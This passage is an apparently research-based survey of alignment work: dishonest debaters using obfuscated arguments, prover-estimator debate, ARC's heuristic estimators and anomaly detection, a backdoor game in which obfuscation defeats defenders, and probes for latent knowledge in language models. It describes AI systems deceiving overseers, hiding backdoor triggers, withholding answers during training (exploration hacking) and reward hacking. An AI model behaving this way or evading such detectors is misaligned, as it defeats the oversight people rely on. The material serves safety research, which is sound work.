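Barnes found a harder problem while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes squirting water. She believed that without friction the water must travel equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that one pipe would squirt farther, using the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

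By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Someone can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. For example, if p is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation does not reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater uses two claims to argue that 91 is prime.

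- No number from 2 to 5 divides 91.
- No number from 6 to 9 divides 91.

Together these would prove the point, because any number below 100 that is not prime has a factor below 10. The honest debater knows that one claim is false, but he cannot work out which from the remainder. With a number this small, he can try dividing and find that 7 is a factor. Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has nearly enough computing power to find its factors. If the dishonest debater halves the range of possible factors ten times, an opponent who can only guess which half to dispute each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending up at the piece that contains the smaller factor.

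A dishonest debater can do the same thing with ordinary claims. To defend a false statement F, she picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both A and "A implies F". If A is true, then "A implies F" is false. Otherwise, the error is in A itself. She can then defend each claim in the same way, which gives four claims with one error among them, then eight, and so on. Barnes and Christiano reported that they could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they had been studying.

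The judge cannot solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. In one honest argument about an iceberg, the team had written out more than 20 claims and reached the end of only one branch. An error in any one of many claims could have ruined the conclusion. A dishonest debater can always respond to an honest argument by saying that it must contain a mistake she can't find, which is also what an honest debater says about an obfuscated argument. A judge who accepts arguments in which nobody can find a flaw will therefore accept obfuscated ones, while a judge who rejects arguments whenever someone suspects a hidden flaw will reject many honest ones.

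Several years earlier, Irving and others had raised the general difficulty that perfect play might need more computation than any debater has. The experiments showed that people could often exploit this difficulty in ordinary language. A breaker working on paper would not have found this out. Still, the evidence comes from one group of researchers and one kind of question. Barnes told a reader that nobody had systematically tested whether other physics experts could find the flaws. In 2025, she wrote that her general recipe might not work for arbitrary claims after all, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised.

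### Looking for a way around it

Under ARC's rules, the breaker had won, and Barnes and Christiano had no repair to offer. They thought debate might be trustworthy only for arguments short enough to check in full or robust enough to survive a few errors, and that many important decisions can't be supported by either kind. They expected the same problem to affect iterated amplification, where a person could divide a question into smaller ones that the AI does not know how to answer. They turned partly to imitative generalisation, the strategy that ARC's breaker defeated a year later in the SmartVault thought experiment.

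In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a version of debate that avoids obfuscation by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For the software example, this would mean documenting every part of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from the same year, explains that even when an AI's own reasoning is short, the version that people can judge may be far too long for the AI to produce.

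### A debater who only has to admit uncertainty

In the 2025 protocol called prover–estimator debate, one AI, the prover Alice, makes the argument. The other, the estimator Bob, only estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the critic no longer has to find the error.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward, which is larger the more his probability favours her answer.
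2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together, these imply a new probability for the whole claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
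5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. In the last round, a human judges the claim, and this verdict replaces Bob's new probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains after step 1, and the stakes rise with each round.

Suppose Alice argues for something false using ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the argument to hold. One is false, but neither player knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument a 0% chance. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. If she picks a subclaim for the human to judge and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is (0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0. Under the earlier rules, Bob would have lost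 unless he found the error.

If all ten subclaims are true and Bob dishonestly gives the same answer, he is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice can win just 0.1 by exposing him. An honest argument then earns little more than an obfuscated one. To limit this problem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. They calculate that ρ is 4 when the conclusion is decided by a majority vote among studies and two-thirds of the studies support a drug.

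By the same definition, the way an argument combines nine true subclaims makes a large difference.

| | All nine must be true | A majority is enough |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 9 | 1.8 |
| Growth factor after four rounds (ρ⁴) | 6,561 | About 10 |

The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly in proportion to the figure in the last row. Brown-Cohen and colleagues multiply the stakes by ρ in each round so that Alice's reward for exposing a lie outweighs everything Bob gained from it earlier.

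They prove that if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, an honest strategy earns her an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument, no matter how much computing power Bob has. They also prove that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who can hold her average score to about this amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly. If she lies on 20% of the questions, for example, he can hold her to about 80% of the honest score. The second result does not require stability, so an unstable argument may prevent an honest Alice from showing that she is right, but it does not help a dishonest one.

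The computation Bob needs is also bounded relative to Alice's, but the bound can be large. It includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, which comes to about 134 million for nine subclaims. This factor does not grow with the length of the question, and a real Bob might need much less computation, but adding more evidence to each round to gain stability raises the bound steeply.

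In the July 2026 version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem of the earlier preprint contained an error, which new co-authors found and fixed.

### Where a breaker would attack next

A breaker can no longer defeat the protocol with a hidden error alone, and must describe a case where one of the theorem's assumptions is false. The obvious assumption to challenge is stability. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the technical work but pointed out that this condition excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original report, and Irving agreed that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods of this kind.

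Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would find it significant that these arguments stop honest debaters from winning but do not let dishonest ones win. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem this way. Anyone can be safe from obfuscation by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, she said, and the hard part is telling the honest arguments from the obfuscated ones. On this view, the theorem shows how to reject a bad argument with reasonable effort, but not how many good ones the judge must also reject. If a developer needs an answer and the safe method cannot give one, the method is not competitive.

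Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose making some unstable arguments stable by collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. With three pieces of evidence that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time if all three come from the same faulty instrument. The protocol does not check for independence, so a dishonest Alice could present one source as three. Safety therefore depends on the evidence being independent, which someone has to verify by other means.

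The players' knowledge is another weak point. One reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was but Bob did not. Irving replied that the two should be copies of the same model or similar models, and that the guarantee fails if Alice is much stronger. Alice must also be able to answer all the subclaims of an honest argument. Barnes noted that a model might know things it cannot justify with an argument people can understand, so even a better protocol would not fully solve ELK.

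Charlie Steiner, another reader, asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as rating every cheerful claim as probable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could choose ones that exploit the bias. Bob would then lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving called this a big issue. The UK AI Security Institute, where he works, has since listed the problem among those it invites researchers to solve. The institute also asks for a protocol that prevents exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds its best answer so that training cannot reinforce it.

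These problems matter because the institute wants to use debate as part of a case that an AI is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, lists a protocol free of obfuscated arguments as one requirement for such a case. In a summary of the sketch, the institute adds good human input and a guarantee that the model explores well enough in training, and limits the claim to low-stakes contexts. This limit fits the theorem, which is about averages and shows at best that Alice will answer almost all questions correctly. A builder who expects that the AI will have to work on the first try must also worry about the few questions she may get wrong.

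### Whether training would find the honest strategy

The theorem guarantees that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training will produce him. The procedure in the proof cannot be run in practice because it requires the true answers. So even if the proof is correct, a breaker can describe a training run that fails to produce such a Bob.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train such a pair. They used small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters), multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger commercial models in place of the human judge. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60% with the smallest model, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. In a transcript from a 3-billion-parameter model, Bob gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, although he could see the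 passage.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say the failures are not due only to scale. Their experiment cannot establish this. They list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among its limitations. A model that cannot break a question into relevant parts would fail under almost any debate protocol. They also trained Bob on the judge's verdicts about individual subclaims, whereas in the protocol the judge decides only the last one. They did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say their results do not refute the theory.

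Irving thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscation, so few people have studied it in detail. He and Barnes want new trials with human participants. Barnes would use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and would test whether they reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau has suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible to the debaters but not to the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a valid proof that the book does not use. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau finds it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

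## ARC's turn from proposals to mathematics

By the end of the contest, ARC's breaker had a counterexample to every proposed change to the training data and every proposed penalty on dishonest reporters. ARC's researchers then turned from looking for another way to train a reporter to asking how a computer could work out why a model produces a particular result.

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues had already suggested that engineers might distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator by the reasons why each one's answers were consistent. For example, if a camera shows healthy, happy people, viewers assume a simple history in which the people are well and the camera is working. Christiano and colleagues listed other histories that would look the same. The camera might be pointing at a film, the people might be actors or automata, or tiny computers might be controlling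 their neurons. In each of these cases, the picture looks normal only because somebody worked to make it look that way. They expected the idea to raise philosophical problems that alignment researchers had struggled with for years. To use it, they would first have to define a reason precisely enough for a computer to check one.

### Arguments weaker than proofs

ARC doubted that either of the two established ways to explain a network's behavior would be enough. Interpretability researchers try to understand how a network works inside, but some networks may work in ways that people can't understand. A computer can check a formal proof that nobody understands, but such proofs may be too hard to find even for simple facts about very small networks. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for something in between, an argument that a computer can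 check but that gives only a best guess.

Mathematicians often make such guesses. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. But a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x being prime is independent of x + 2 being prime, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This grows without limit as N grows, which suggests that there are infinitely many pairs.

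The argument relies on what Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence. When nobody knows of a connection between two events A and B, one estimates that

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

and revises the estimate if a connection turns up. For twin primes, a prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too and therefore twice as likely to be prime as a random number. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. A correction can also destroy an estimate. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until one notices that x or x + 1 must be even.

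Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that could do this kind of reasoning. The program, which they call a heuristic estimator, would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess. They listed six properties a good estimator should have.

- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It accepts proofs. Given a proof that a quantity is not negative, for instance, it never returns a negative estimate.
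- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- It treats two quantities as independent unless an argument connects them.

They knew of no estimator with all six. The simplest candidate treats the steps of a calculation as independent. In one small logical circuit with three random inputs, it gives a 30/64 chance (about 47%) that the output is 1. The true chance is 2/8 (25%), and the estimate is wrong because two of the steps share an input.

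An estimator that tracks only some of the connections between quantities can do even worse. Suppose five quantities each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with each neighbour, so neighbours tend to rise and fall together. If the estimator treats the uncalculated covariances as zero, the variance of the first minus the second plus the third minus the fourth plus the fifth comes out as 5 − (2 × 4 × 0.9) = −2.2, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative. Filling in the missing values sensibly gives about 1 in this case, but Christiano and colleagues did not know how to do this in general.

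Christiano and colleagues also found that true arguments can mislead an estimator if someone chooses them for that purpose, and that a debate between two sides does not solve the problem. Suppose 100 hidden numbers are 2 and another 200 are −1, so their sum is 0. The estimator correctly expects each hidden number to be 0 on average. One debater reveals fifty of the 2s and the other reveals fifty of the −1s. The estimate becomes 100 − 50 = 50, although both debaters told the truth and had equal time. Christiano and colleagues thought this problem was serious only for badly behaved quantities. If a subtler version affected quantities in general, they wrote, it would call the entire project into question.

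### Noticing an unusual reason

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano explained how he wanted to use the arguments. Suppose a predictor forecasts that the vault's camera will keep showing a diamond. Engineers would proceed in three steps.

1. Collect scenes in which nobody has tampered with the camera.
2. Find a heuristic argument that explains why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those scenes.
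3. For each new plan, check whether the same argument still explains the forecast.

If a thief is going to put a picture in front of the camera, the predictor will still forecast that the camera will show a diamond, but for a different reason than usual. Engineers can detect that difference and reject the plan. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It doesn't involve a reporter, so training cannot produce a human simulator in place of an honest reporter. It also doesn't require people to understand the predictor's concepts, as imitative generalisation did, which is why that method failed under ontology mismatch.

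But unusual reasons are not always bad. In a 2023 AXRP interview, Daniel Filan and ARC's Mark Xu discussed how to relate anomalies inside a network to bad behaviour as one of the main problems. If the explanation is very detailed, a new lamp in the vault might set off the alarm. If it is very general, such as "the predictor forecasts whatever will reach the camera", it also covers the thief's picture. Somebody has to choose an explanation between these extremes without having seen the tampering it is meant to catch. A commenter on Christiano's post raised another difficulty, that in the typical important case an AI would want to do things for unusual reasons.

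The method also needs a heuristic estimator, which ARC didn't have. Other researchers have tried simpler substitutes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston and colleagues trained detectors to flag cases that differed substantially from those in training, using many features and scoring rules. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked for every model and task. They concluded that such methods might be useful in low-stakes settings but would probably have to improve before being used in high-stakes ones. These results are weak evidence about ARC's version, which can't be tested until it is defined.

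### A contest over a hidden trigger

ARC could study a related problem exactly without first defining what a reason is. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues used backdoors as a stand-in for an AI that cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when those signs are missing. They set up a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that output 0 or 1.

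1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f and decides how likely each input is.
2. Chance picks one input to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, which gives the opposite answer to f on the trigger but differs from f on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half of the time, and has to say which.

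The defender can read the complete description of the function, and the attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The game resembles builder–breaker, with the defender as builder, but the players do not have to judge whether a scenario is plausible. The rules define exactly what each side may do, and a proof determines who wins.

The attacker must not choose the trigger. Consider functions that return 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose the f that returns 1 on it, then an f* that returns 1 on a different input. The trigger would look like any other input on which f* returns 0, so the defender could only guess.

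A defender with unlimited computing time wins when ε is small enough compared with the variety of functions the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension measures this variety as the largest number of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000. The defender tries the function on 200 random inputs and uses the answers to predict what an ordinary function would output on the suspicious input. The chance that f and f* differ on any of the 200 is at most about 20%. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and reports a backdoor if the vote differs from the function's actual answer. If the VC dimension is 2, the bound that Christiano and colleagues prove guarantees the defender about a 97% chance of winning. If it is 100, the bound guarantees no better than a 50% chance.

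This method can take impossibly long, so ARC also asked what a defender can do in a reasonable time. If a program can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, a defender can efficiently protect it. The reverse is not true. In an idealised model of computing, ARC describes a class of random functions that are easy to defend but that no efficient program can learn. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an f* close enough to f.

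Decision trees are a more natural case in which defending is faster than learning. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, with an answer at the end of each branch. When every input is equally likely, a random input reaches the end of a particular branch of 30 questions about one time in a billion. Even in a tree with 1,000 branches, the chance that a random input needs 30 or more questions is less than one in a million. f and f* disagree on the trigger, so the trigger must follow a long branch in at least one of them. If it followed a branch of only five questions in each, the two functions would disagree on at least 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) inputs. The defender therefore only has to count the questions and report a backdoor if there are too many.

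Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it is based on how the function reaches its answer. They say they lack examples of such defences. One obvious extension, checking a formula made of logic gates for a gate whose inputs form a very rare pattern, fails. Thomas Read, who helped with the research, found a formula with a backdoor in which every gate receives every pattern at least one-eighth of the time.

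The defender loses when the attacker can use any circuit of reasonable size. Cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which means scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of any two programs with the same behaviour. If it is possible, and if some other standard cryptographic assumptions hold, the attacker can scramble both f and f*. The two functions differ on a single input, but no efficient defender can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing, even if it can read the whole program and knows the trigger.

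For ARC, this kind of counterexample is stronger than those in the ELK report because anyone can check the proof, but weaker because the attacker builds the function deliberately, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like it. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be scrambled in a looser sense, since researchers already find networks hard to reverse-engineer.

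The game also differs from the problem ARC cares about because its trigger is random, whereas a deceptive AI would not choose at random when to misbehave. ARC's researchers think the majority-vote defence may depend on this randomness. They also dislike the defence because it trains new functions, and they suspect that a similar training process produces the deception in the first place.

### No coincidence without a cause

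ARC's search for explanations would be pointless if networks could behave well for no reason. Its researchers assume this does not happen, and call the assumption the no-coincidence principle. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), the principle is that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that can adequately explain it to the estimator.

One of ARC's examples is a reversible circuit, which rearranges the 2ᴺ possible inputs on N bits. With three bits there are 8 inputs and 8! = 40,320 ways to arrange them, so a random arrangement leaves every input in its place about once in 40,000 times. With five bits the chance is about 1 in 10³⁵. If somebody found a random-looking five-bit circuit that left every input unchanged, the principle implies there would be a reason, perhaps that the second half of the circuit undoes the first.

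Fermat's last theorem provides an example of such a reason. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. As Christiano and colleagues explain, the presumption of independence gives the wrong answer when n is 3. It predicts about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million, but there are none. The probability of finding none by chance is about 5%. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a particular formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. An estimator given this argument would change its probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

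The example supports the principle, but mathematicians needed great ingenuity to find the explanation. ARC needs there to be a reason for everything a network does, and a way to find that reason efficiently enough for developers to use. A breaker could accept the principle and still describe a network whose explanation takes longer to find than the network took to train, much as ARC's breaker argued that science might be less efficient than gradient descent.

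In 2025 David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, published a sequence of posts about ARC's overall plan and the obstacles to it, including a post on anomaly detection. ARC announced the sequence on its blog. According to a newer account by another researcher, much of what ARC now considers central came after these posts.

### Dividing by a billion instead of a thousand

The newer account is *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Mike Winer, a physicist at ARC writing in a personal capacity. He describes a plan in which engineers would watch a model during training, note each new structure that appears in it, and give this information to an estimator as advice. The estimator would calculate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and the engineers would then train the model until that probability was acceptably small.

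Testing alone cannot measure this probability if catastrophes are as rare as one in a quadrillion decisions, the figure in Christiano's example. An estimator based on the model's internal workings might detect the danger even if no catastrophe has ever been observed.

ARC calls an estimator mechanistic if it never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either in the whole model or in any part of it. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of the word. He gives the example of a function from number theory that equals +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors, such as 6 (2 × 3), and −1 for numbers with an odd number, such as 8 (2 × 2 × 2). The task is to estimate the function's average over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, or about a billion.

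Suppose somebody works out the function for 1,000 of these numbers, and the results add up to 40.

| | Assumption about the other numbers | Calculation | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | They resemble the 1,000 | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 0.04 |
| Mechanistic estimate | They average zero | 40 ÷ 2³⁰ | About 0.00000004 |

The mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one value gives no information about another, so the 1,000 results change only their own share of the total. If the presumption is right, the true average is probably within about 0.00003 of zero. The sample's 0.04 is then mostly noise, since samples of 1,000 are typically off by about 0.03, and the mechanistic estimate would be roughly a thousand times more accurate than the sample average.

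If the presumption is wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate. Mathematicians have proved that the two values are about equally common, but not that the values are independent. Winer says independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. If +1 were slightly more common, sampling would gradually reveal this, but the mechanistic estimate would stay close to zero until someone supplied an argument that explained the difference. ARC relies on the no-coincidence principle to claim that such an argument would exist.

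ARC's current conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on random networks with that architecture. An architecture is the layout of a network, without the numbers that training gives it.

ARC's best result concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network in which each layer of numbers feeds into the next. Its algorithm uses the network's parameters to estimate the average output on random inputs, and it reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. Hilton describes similar methods for other random problems, such as counting the solutions to a random set of logical conditions. ARC has also started a public contest to improve its estimates for random perceptrons. Anyone can measure an algorithm's error and running time, whereas entrants in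 the ELK contest depended on ARC to judge whether a counterexample was plausible.

The words "random examples" make the principle much weaker than ARC's old standard, because an estimator can fail badly on some networks as long as it does well on average. The perceptron algorithm shows how much this helps. It uses cumulant propagation, which passes a summary of the numbers in one layer (their averages and how they are connected) to the next. ARC had tried this technique in 2022 and rejected it as a general estimator because it could give a circuit a probability below 0 or above 1, but it works for most random perceptrons.

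A trained network isn't random, however. Gradient descent has adjusted its parameters billions of times, and a deceptive network would be one of the unusual cases that an average can hide. Winer hopes to get around this by treating an unusual network as a typical product of some other process. AlphaZero, an AI that learned board games by playing against itself, has a huge number of parameters, but the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training would be enough to recreate them all. An estimator given a description like this as advice might handle AlphaZero as easily as a random network. Because the shortest description may take as long to run as the original training, Winer suggests a series of longer descriptions that run faster.

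He calls many of these ideas half-baked and says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

### Watching the network learn

ARC plans to monitor training because of the result about scrambled circuits. If the finished network could be scrambled beyond recovery, no method of reading it would work in the worst case. But the engineers who run the training process can observe it. Christiano and colleagues had pointed out that the defender in their game would easily find the trigger if she had the secret key the attacker used to build the function. The record of how the network changed during training might serve as that key.

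According to Winer, each time the model learns a new fact, the engineers would add it to the estimator's advice. If the model later planned a catastrophe using chemistry that no human knew, the estimator's advice would already include that chemistry. This is a new answer to the SmartVault attack, in which the AI exploited a property of transistors that nobody watching understood. ARC's earlier builder had tried to teach such facts to people, but the new one would give them to a program, so people would not need to understand them. Winer agrees that this plan can be described, very loosely, as training a second model that is known to be honest.

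He believes monitoring is necessary but does not claim to know how to do it. The engineers would have to recognise each structure as it formed, among billions of small changes to the parameters, and put it into a form the estimator could use. ARC has no complete list of the types of structure and no good way to record them. If monitoring took much more computation than training itself, the strategy would fail ARC's requirement that it be competitive.

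The plan has other gaps. The estimator requires information about the inputs the model will receive, and users' questions to a chatbot do not follow a simple mathematical pattern. Winer thinks it is safe to learn about these inputs by ordinary sampling, because training has shaped the model to look good to people and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has shaped the outside world to do so. ARC has spent very little time on this problem. It has also done little recent work on how to define a good outcome mathematically. Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda and does not expect that ARC can test it for years.

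Anomaly detection, the idea that connected the mathematics to ELK, is now an optional part of the plan. Winer says it would solve both deception and reward hacking if it worked, and that many of his colleagues are still optimistic. But nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and Winer cannot explain how it would work and doubts anyone else at ARC can. For now it is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studies why models do well in training at all.

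### What became of the forecasts

In 2021 Christiano and his colleagues made several predictions about how their research would go.

| Prediction in 2021 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story | ARC has a plan, but important parts of it are missing |
| 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution | Nobody knows |
| 25% chance of major progress on ELK within a year | A new line of research within the year, but no solution |
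| Significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why ELK is hard | Mixed |

None of this clearly refutes Christiano. He set no date for finding a strategy, and giving an event a 25% chance means expecting it not to happen. The last prediction came from the ELK report rather than from Christiano alone, and it was the most optimistic. By the end of 2022 ARC had made progress, with a new way of thinking about the problem and an exact statement of some open questions, but it had neither a strategy that worked nor an explanation of why none could. The report also correctly predicted that if ARC got stuck, it would be in a state very different from that of 2021.

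The result about scrambled circuits comes closest to a general explanation of why alignment might be impossible, the second kind of victory Christiano described in *My research methodology*. It describes a precise hard case and suggests that it might help to assume the defender can see how the model was made. ARC took more than two years to reach the result, which concerns planted backdoors rather than ELK.

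Opinions inside ARC are more favourable than this list suggests. One researcher, who first interned at ARC in 2022, wrote on its blog that conceptual and theoretical progress was faster in 2025 than at any time since that internship. Winer describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which the matching sampling principle produces concrete technical problems, and solving them clarifies the overall plan. ARC can also now give separate problems to academics who specialise in different kinds of function.

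Sceptics of theoretical alignment research have long complained that it gets poor feedback and has little connection to real dangers. The ELK report acknowledged that many machine-learning researchers felt this way, and answered that the builder–breaker game supplied enough feedback. ARC's mathematical work now gets much better feedback, because researchers can test whether an estimator beats sampling on random perceptrons. However, its connection to real dangers has become harder to see. Every counterexample in the ELK report ended with an AI deceiving people, but researchers can't learn anything about deception from a better estimate for a random network until somebody extends the method to trained ones.

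ARC says that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models", and that it accepts this drawback because it can consider many ideas quickly. When it wrote this, it expected to keep working on similar theoretical problems until it became more pessimistic about solving them or grew large enough to take on other work. Winer thinks that good toy examples of finding structure and using it in an estimate would be a huge win, and that continued failure to produce any would be "a huge red flag".

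## The rejected strategy tried on language models

In the first SmartVault round, the breaker defeated the strategy of training a reporter only on questions people can answer, because a human simulator would do as well in training as an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues put off experiments until someone had found a method that handled the simple cases. Since 2022, other researchers have tried this strategy and several related ones on real language models. The methods have often worked better than the breaker's story might suggest, though far from perfectly. But the best-known experiments leave out the conditions in which a human simulator would be easiest to learn.

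### Searching for truth without labels

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, without changing the model. The probe corresponds to ARC's reporter.

People's labels are what make the human simulator a good fit to the training data, so one approach is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a pattern in the activations that behaves as truth should. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), presents a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". The probe estimates the probability that each answer is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

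loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe that avoids contradiction by always answering 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nearly all of those datasets.

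| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly, corrected for a bias towards one answer | 67.2% |
| CCS, without labels | 71.2% |
| A probe trained on the right answers | 83.7% |

They also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS can find the correct answer when a model gives a false one came mainly from UnifiedQA.

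CCS resembles ARC's penalty for inconsistent answers, and a breaker can object that people's beliefs are fairly consistent too. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved a stronger result. For any division of the questions into two groups, such as those with and without the letter x, a probe that answers "yes" with certainty for one group and "no" with certainty for the other has zero loss. The loss therefore cannot distinguish truth from any other pattern, and the probe will tend to find whichever pattern is most prominent in the activations.

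Their experiments showed that this happens in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, the prompt included a random opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the tone of the review. A third prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always getting companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

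These probes look like human simulators, but Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the film-review probe may only have detected whether the prompt used the same word, "positive" or "negative", in both places. They still expect better methods to encounter simulated beliefs. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

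Methods that use no labels have improved since then. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes internal coherence maximisation, which starts with a model's own guesses, removes any contradictions, then repeatedly trains the model on part of the data and relabels the rest, so that the labels come to predict one another. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this and similar methods have matched the accuracy of models trained on the right answers. The paper attributes this to coherence acting as a regulariser that favours answers that are easy for the original model to describe. That should work well when the truth is the most coherent pattern, but it doesn't protect against a common human mistake that is equally coherent.

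### Reading a model that answers falsely

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues came closer to ARC's original strategy in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make a systematic mistake when it mentions Bob. In the addition dataset, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks 21 + 34 is 65.

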